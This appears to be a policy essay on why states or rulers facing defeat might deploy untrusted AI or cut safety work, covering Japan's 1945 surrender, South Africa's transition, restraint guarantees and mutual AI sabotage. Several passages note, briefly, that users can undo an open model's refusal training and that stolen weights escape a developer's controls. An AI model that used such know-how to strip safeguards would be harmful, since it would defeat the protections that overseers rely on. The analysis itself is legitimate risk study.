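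Fearon's theory of preventive war depends on fast shifts in power, but he doubts that AI would shift power enough to make a nuclear power helpless. In his essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI would not let a country destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces in one strike or build a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test either plan realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. If he is right, a nuclear power that loses the race will still be able to deter an invasion, much as the Soviet Union could in 1991.

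That would remove the strongest reason for a declining nuclear power to deploy an AI it doesn't trust, but not every reason. A rival with a far richer economy could still dictate terms on trade or territory without invading. States without nuclear weapons would not have this protection. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, adds that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thinks its deterrent is about to fail therefore faces the same decision as one that is right.

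Doubts about preventive attack are also less reassuring about AI than they seem. A government that fears decline but dares not attack a nuclear-armed rival is still afraid, and may gamble in some other way. Cutting safety work is an obvious option because it happens inside the country's own laboratories, has no immediate downside and gives the rival no clear reason to retaliate.

### Who could get hold of such a system?

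An actor without a capable AI of its own has to buy, steal or download one. In late 2026, a few companies, mostly American, make the most advanced systems, and Chinese developers are their main competition. Katzke and Futerman expect that only well-resourced states that control laboratories, data centres and chip factories could build superintelligence. They think the United States and its allies are best placed to do so and that China may be able to compete.

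Anyone with an internet connection can pay to use many advanced AI systems, and a government under sanctions could try to do so through a front company. But the supplier runs the system on its own computers, where it can watch for misuse and cut a customer off. A ruler who relied on such a service as his last defence would be taking a serious risk, because a foreign company could shut off his access within hours.

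Stealing the weights would solve that problem. Katzke and Futerman think capable states may be able to do this despite strict security, and point out that Soviet spies obtained key information from the American project to build the first atomic bomb. A thief would still need enough chips to run the system, and would lack the developers who knew how it had behaved in testing and what they had done to restrain it. A stolen AI is therefore likely to be untrusted, even if its original owner had good reason to rely on it.

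The easiest AI to obtain is an open model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. These models are generally somewhat less capable than the best closed ones, but nobody can withdraw them, and users can undo much of the training that makes them refuse dangerous requests. An army with competent programmers could connect one to its drones or use it to attack an enemy's networks. This probably would not save a side that was otherwise certain to lose, but a desperate commander might hope it would.

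The table gives rough judgements about who could do what.

| Actor | Build | Buy access | Steal | Use an open model | Most plausible kind of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornered ruler | No | Perhaps, until the supplier cuts him off | Only if his spies have already done it | Yes, with some computers and technicians | Deploying an unreliable system, or accepting an AI's help |
| Ruling group with an army | Only modest systems | Perhaps, through front companies | Perhaps, with skilled hackers | Yes | Letting software control weapons, or deploying an unreliable system |
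| Declining major power | China could; few others could compete | Often unnecessary or unwise | Yes | Yes | Cutting safety work, or automating military and nuclear decisions |

A cornered ruler has the strongest personal reason to gamble, but his options are also the worst. He has little time and perhaps not much electricity, and his best engineers may already have left the country. Unless he has prepared, he will probably have to use whatever AI his forces can download or have already installed.

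A ruling group is in a better position because it may control weapons, hackers and technical staff for years before it faces collapse. Its members also may not all need to agree. A few of Iran's mid-level commanders, who no longer need Tehran's permission to act, could connect a downloaded AI system to their weapons while most of their colleagues were looking for a way out. How much they could achieve would depend heavily on how capable open models were by then.

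Of the three, a declining major power could do the most harm, because it might build or steal a highly capable system, connect it to a large arsenal and run it on computers that no outsider controls. It is also under the least immediate pressure. It might have years to act, and could use them to test its AI properly if it were willing to fall further behind meanwhile.

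## What could reassure those whom exile cannot?

Other governments could use those years to make a declining power less afraid. They could try something similar with a threatened ruling group or a leader devoted to a cause. In each case, someone would have to promise to protect whatever the actor fears for, and the actor would need a reason to think the promise would hold after it gave up its chance to gamble.

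### Conceding part of the cause

By June 1945 Japan had lost most of its fleet, and American bombers were burning its cities. Japan's leaders nevertheless pledged at an imperial conference on 8 June to fight "to the bitter end" to uphold the national polity, the political order centred on the emperor, according to American Heritage. In the Potsdam Declaration of 26 July, the Allies demanded that Japan's armed forces surrender unconditionally, promised stern justice for war criminals and left the emperor's future open.

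On 10 August, after two atomic bombs and a Soviet attack in Manchuria, Japan accepted the declaration on the understanding that the emperor would keep his prerogatives as sovereign. In the Allied answer the next day, Byrnes (1945), the American secretary of state, neither accepted nor refused this condition, but wrote that the emperor's authority would be subject to the Allied supreme commander. In a sentence reproduced in ibiblio's *Japan Surrenders*, he also left Japan's eventual form of government to the free choice of its people. The Allies also took some care over the emperor's dignity. A draft that the U.S. State Department sent to China for approval required him to sign the surrender. The British objected, and the final text, in "The World and Japan" Database's *Communications Exchanged in Connection with Surrender* (1945), required him only to authorise it.

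The war minister, Anami Korechika, and the two chiefs of staff thought this answer put the throne at risk, but Hirohito chose to trust it. Japan accepted the Allied terms on 14 August. That night a group of officers occupied the palace grounds to stop him from announcing the surrender. Anami declined to join them and killed himself, and the general commanding the Tokyo region persuaded the rebels to give up. The concession satisfied the emperor, and most of the others who shared the cause would obey him, though it did not satisfy all of them.

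Most of these men had no promise of personal safety. After the war a tribunal sentenced the army's chief of staff, Umezu Yoshijiro, to life imprisonment and the foreign minister, Togo Shigenori, to twenty years. Hirohito's concern for the throne is harder to separate from concern for his own safety, because keeping the throne also helped him avoid trial.

Historians disagree about how much the Allied answer mattered compared with the bombs and the Soviet attack. American leaders said for many years that the bombs had ended the war, according to History News Network's *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*. Historians who stress the Soviet attack point out that Japan had already endured the destruction of dozens of cities, and that its leaders had hoped Moscow would mediate. According to *HIROHITO DECIDES FATE OF HIS NATION*, Hirohito, in light of the Soviet attack, told his closest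 adviser to "quickly control the situation". His announcements support both views. His broadcast of 15 August mentioned a new and cruel bomb, while his message to the armed forces two days later mentioned the Soviet Union and not the bomb. He may have given each audience the reason it would find easiest to accept.

An earlier promise about the emperor would probably not have been enough by itself. In July, Japan's ambassador in Moscow advised Togo to accept any terms that preserved the throne, and Togo refused. Until 9 August, the inner war council also wanted Japan to disarm its own troops, try its own war criminals and avoid or limit an occupation. The council then split evenly over whether to insist on all four conditions or only on the emperor's position. The bombs and the Soviet attack seem to have persuaded Hirohito to drop the other three conditions, and the Allied answer made it possible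 to give way on the emperor's position too.

Once Japan had disarmed, it could not enforce the Allied terms. The US government told General Douglas MacArthur, the supreme commander, that it would honour the Potsdam Declaration as its own stated policy but did not consider it a contract with Japan (Truman Library, 1945). The emperor kept his throne largely because he was useful. He could order several million soldiers to lay down their arms, and in January 1946 MacArthur warned that putting him on trial might require a million occupation troops.

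Hitler had no comparable condition that the Allies could have met. They could leave Japan's emperor in place while dismantling his empire, but Hitler's cause was conquest and racial domination, which they were fighting to end. Even a ceremonial role for the Nazi party would have preserved much of what they objected to. Hitler also considered surrender itself a disgrace. A concession can help only if the leader values something that the other side can tolerate after the war.

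### Protecting a whole group

A ruling group needs a promise that covers people of every rank, and South Africa's white minority got one in 1993. Whites were about an eighth of the population but ran the army, the police and most of the civil service. Many feared for their jobs, property or lives under majority rule. In 1992 Joe Slovo, a Communist leader allied with Nelson Mandela's African National Congress (ANC), proposed "sunset clauses", concessions that would expire after a few years.

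Under South Africa's interim constitution of 1993, any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could claim a share of cabinet posts for the next five years, and a party with 80 could name a deputy president. The National Party, which had ruled since 1948, won 82 seats in April 1994, and its leader, F. W. de Klerk, became a deputy president under Mandela. Civil servants kept their jobs and pensions.

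Soldiers and policemen could get amnesty for political crimes, but each had to apply individually and fully disclose what he had done. Of about 7,100 applicants, 849 received amnesty. Applicants came from all sides, and many were ordinary prisoners hoping for release, so the low number does not mean that the new government broke its word to the security forces.

No foreign army enforced this settlement, but whites could believe in it partly because they kept some means of defence after the election. General Georg Meiring, who had led the old army, commanded the new one until 1998, while former ANC guerrillas joined its ranks. The new government also needed white South Africans' taxes and skills. The National Party left the cabinet in 1996, well before the five years were up, which suggests that its leaders no longer thought the guarantee essential.

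Most groups fighting a civil war are in a weaker position. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), the political scientist Barbara Walter studied 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990. Only 20% ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55% of wars between states. States can make peace and keep their armies behind their own borders, whereas the two sides in a civil war usually have to merge their forces or disband them. A side that disarms has no protection if the other later breaks the agreement.

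An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that fighting on is worth 20 to a weakened group, a settlement that holds is worth 50, and a settlement that the other side breaks after the group has disarmed is worth −100. If *k* is the chance that the settlement holds, the group should sign only if

50*k* − 100(1 − *k*) > 20,

which requires *k* to be above 80%. Raising the value of the settlement to 80, perhaps with more cabinet posts, lowers the threshold to about 67%. If the group instead keeps enough weapons to limit its loss from betrayal to −20, the threshold falls to about 57%. Better terms help, but in this example protection against betrayal helps more.

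An outside army can provide that protection. Walter found that negotiations succeeded whenever a third party agreed to enforce the terms, and usually failed otherwise, whatever the parties' aims or ethnicity. The result is strong but the sample is small, since only eight of the 41 wars (20%) ended in a settlement. Outside powers may also prefer to guarantee agreements that already look likely to hold. Later cases suggest that the guarantor's strength and commitment matter too. The United Nations sent a few hundred unarmed observers to Angola to monitor the 1991 agreement with Savimbi, which collapsed the next year. It sent a larger armed force to Rwanda in 1993, but most of its soldiers left after the genocide began.

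A comparable guarantee for Syria's Alawites or Iran's Revolutionary Guards would have required foreign troops in the country before the old forces disarmed, and few governments would volunteer to send them.

Letting a group keep weapons during a transition also leaves it able to gamble if the transition goes badly. A mediator worried about AI could therefore ask the group to give up its most dangerous systems first and its ordinary weapons last. Rifles and armoured vehicles can protect a community from revenge without anyone having to rely on an untrusted AI. South Africa followed a similar order, though not as part of the bargain over its transition. Its government dismantled its six nuclear bombs by 1991, three years before the election, while the army kept its other weapons. It did this mainly because the war in Angola had become less threatening, and perhaps also to keep the bombs from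 an ANC government.

### Promising not to use an advantage

No peacekeeping force could protect China or the United States from the other. If one of them gains overwhelming power through AI, the other will depend on a restraint guarantee, a stronger state's credible promise not to use its power to destroy a weaker one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could give such a guarantee. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will necessarily bring a decisive strategic advantage, but think rivals who fear one might start a preventive war. They add briefly that the same fear could lead rivals to develop and deploy AI more recklessly.

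One difficulty is that a promise has to hold after the United States has become much stronger, when today's penalties for breaking it may seem trivial. The rising state in the earlier two-period example had the same problem. Patell and Guest also stress that intentions can change. A new president may want different things, and so may the same president after acquiring enormous power. Even a rival that correctly judges the current government to be peaceful cannot safely assume that it will stay peaceful.

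Governments often try to prove their intentions by making a sacrifice, and Patell and Guest use a simple model to explain which sacrifices are convincing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aggressive state would gain 100 by using its advantage against a rival, while a restrained state would gain nothing. Either would lose 30 in a preventive war. A sunk cost is a loss that the state bears whatever it does later, such as the loss from scrapping some useful weapons. A restrained state would accept a loss of up to 30 to avoid the war. An aggressive state would accept up to 130, because it would also gain the opportunity to dominate its rival. A sunk cost therefore does not distinguish the two states or change what the aggressive one will do later.

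Tying hands means arranging to suffer a penalty only if the promise is broken. The table shows the aggressive state's choice after it gains its advantage.

| Commitment made beforehand | Value of using the advantage | Value of holding back | What an aggressive state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | Uses it |
| Sunk cost of 40 | 60 | −40 | Uses it |
| Penalty of 40 for breaking the promise | 60 | 0 | Uses it |
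| Penalty of 120 for breaking the promise | −20 | 0 | Holds back |

Accepting the large penalty reassures a rival because even an aggressive state would then do better by holding back. It usually does not reveal which kind of state the rival is facing, since both kinds would accept the penalty to avoid a war.

A penalty that large would be hard to find. A president who breaks a public promise usually risks anger at home and retaliation abroad. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy if they thought they would benefit, and other countries could do little to a state that no longer needed their cooperation.

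Patell and Guest therefore consider escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the state keeps its promise. If the third party returns it on a fixed date, an aggressive state can wait until then to break its promise. They suggest placing a large number of AI chips in a country where the United States has little control. American companies could use the chips remotely as long as the United States kept its promise, and the host could seize or destroy them if it didn't. But the chips would have to be worth more than domination, and a state with an overwhelming advantage might try to recapture them during its attack. The host could reduce that risk by destroying the chips as soon as the attack began.

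A foreclosure guarantee would make the feared attack impossible, or at least very difficult. The United States might build AI systems that lack the abilities needed for such an attack or reliably refuse to help with it, or weapons that work only in response to aggression. If rivals were certain that it had done this for every relevant system, they would have no reason to fear those systems. But developers cannot yet make AI refuse that reliably, and inspectors would have to check known systems and rule out hidden ones. An AI that cannot design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that help people design them. It might also help build a successor without the same limits, and preventing this could mean locking in the behaviour of later systems so that nobody could correct it.

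The more practical measures in *Demonstrating Restraint* are weaker. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that describe how its AI systems should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more control over secret weapons programmes and first strikes. The wording of such controls would matter. One bill from 2014 covered combat operations by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week, so it might not cover a short attack by autonomous weapons. New rules for AI weapons could also frighten a rival, who might take them as a sign that such weapons are close.

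### How much reassurance is enough?

Patell and Guest think it will be very difficult to reassure a rival that is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage and want to use it, though perhaps possible with major technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful about a rival with a realistic degree of uncertainty, because reassurance only has to bring its fear below the level at which it would attack.

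Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rival would lose 30 by starting a preventive war and 200 by being destroyed later. It should attack only if it thinks the chance of being destroyed is above 15%. If it is sure that the United States will gain the power to destroy it, it can remain at peace only if it thinks the chance that the United States will use that power against it is below 15%. But suppose it thinks there is only a 50% chance that AI can give any state such power, and a 60% chance that the United States would get there first if it can. The overall chance of American dominance is then 30%, and the rival can remain at peace even if it thinks the United States would be almost 50% likely to use the power.

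The promise can also be temporary. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may expect to catch up, in which case it needs protection only until it does.

Preventing reckless AI enlistment could take more reassurance than preventing war. Suppose the rival thinks that cutting its own safety work would protect it as well as war would, at a loss of only 10. It should then cut that work whenever it thinks its chance of being destroyed is above 5%. If the chance of American dominance is still 30%, the rival should hold back only if it believes the United States is less than about 17% likely to use that dominance to destroy it.

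### Threatening sabotage instead

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that governments will never trust a rival's promises about superintelligence, and that American assurances would not comfort Russia. It defends Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a strategy described in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Each major power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that could lead to domination or to loss of control of AI. A government that fears decline would not have to rely on its rival's word, because it could act before the balance of power shifted.

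The threats would escalate from spying to covert interference with AI training, then to open cyber attacks, and finally to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain these steps in advance, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake. They also advise against burying or fortifying the largest data centres, because an invulnerable project would look like a bid for dominance.

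Critics doubt that a government would know when to strike. After a nuclear launch, the victim can usually see what has happened and who did it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that AI improves gradually, and a state could hide its project or a rival could see the project but underestimate it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research would be a usable warning sign, since in most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that a threat can deter without an exact line. That is true of some threats, but an unclear line also makes mistakes more likely when both sides are frightened.

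Sabotage might also fail to stop the project. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm used against Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Developers could restore a sabotaged AI from an earlier saved version. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other and both kept going. MIRI suggests setting limits earlier, on advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which outsiders can monitor more easily. These limits would also delay some of the benefits of AI.

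In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr warns of escalation. He thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without nuclear weapons, and that a standing threat to start a war over ambiguous evidence would keep both ready to attack at short notice. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race creates these tensions whether or not anyone adopts their strategy. They have a point, since governments will spy on each other's projects anyway. But the critics can accept that and still doubt that openly threatening sabotage would make matters safer.

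Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, stay close in capability, and make their own societies harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience. For a declining state, resilience has an advantage over any promise from its rival because the state can build much of it itself. A country whose power grid, communications and nuclear forces could survive an AI-assisted attack has less reason to fear losing the race. Mazarr's optimism depends partly on superintelligence arriving slowly and unevenly, and he accepts that governments might panic if they believed otherwise.

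Sabotage and resilience conflict over whether AI projects should be protected. Mazarr wants countries to disperse and protect theirs, while Hendrycks and colleagues want the largest projects to remain vulnerable. If the leading state protects its data centres, the lagging state loses a way to slow it down and may turn to its own untested AI instead. Leaving them exposed gives the lagging state a little more time, but the leader may hurry to finish before an attack. Neither arrangement would reassure a weaker country that could not sabotage its rivals and had too little money for resilience.

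### When no promise will work

A leader who refuses on principle, and whose cause others cannot tolerate, will not respond to any of these promises. Threatening to punish him will not help much either if he has already accepted his own death and his country's ruin. Outsiders can then try to keep dangerous AI out of his hands.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose keeping advanced chips and AI models away from terrorists and small hostile states, whose behaviour they consider too unpredictable for deterrence. Governments would record where advanced chips go and prevent smuggling, perhaps using chips that can report their location. Companies would guard the weights of their best models and check who their customers are. These measures would be most useful against a ruler who had not yet prepared. They would do little about an open model that his forces had already downloaded, and a major power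 with its own chips and developers could largely ignore them.

The remaining safeguard is that the leader's subordinates might refuse. Speer and many local officials obstructed Hitler's demolition orders, and the Tokyo coup failed because senior commanders would not join it. A ruler who wanted to connect an untrusted AI to his missiles would also need technicians to do the work and officers to give them access. Foreign governments could promise to protect anyone who prevented the connection, even if he never openly changed sides. They would be asking less of him than Trump asked of Iranian soldiers when he told them to lay down their weapons, because a technician can report a fault or delay a repair without announcing that he has deserted. His superiors might still kill him if they found out.

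Training the AI to refuse such orders would add little protection if the ruler had the model's weights and a few technicians willing to undo that training.
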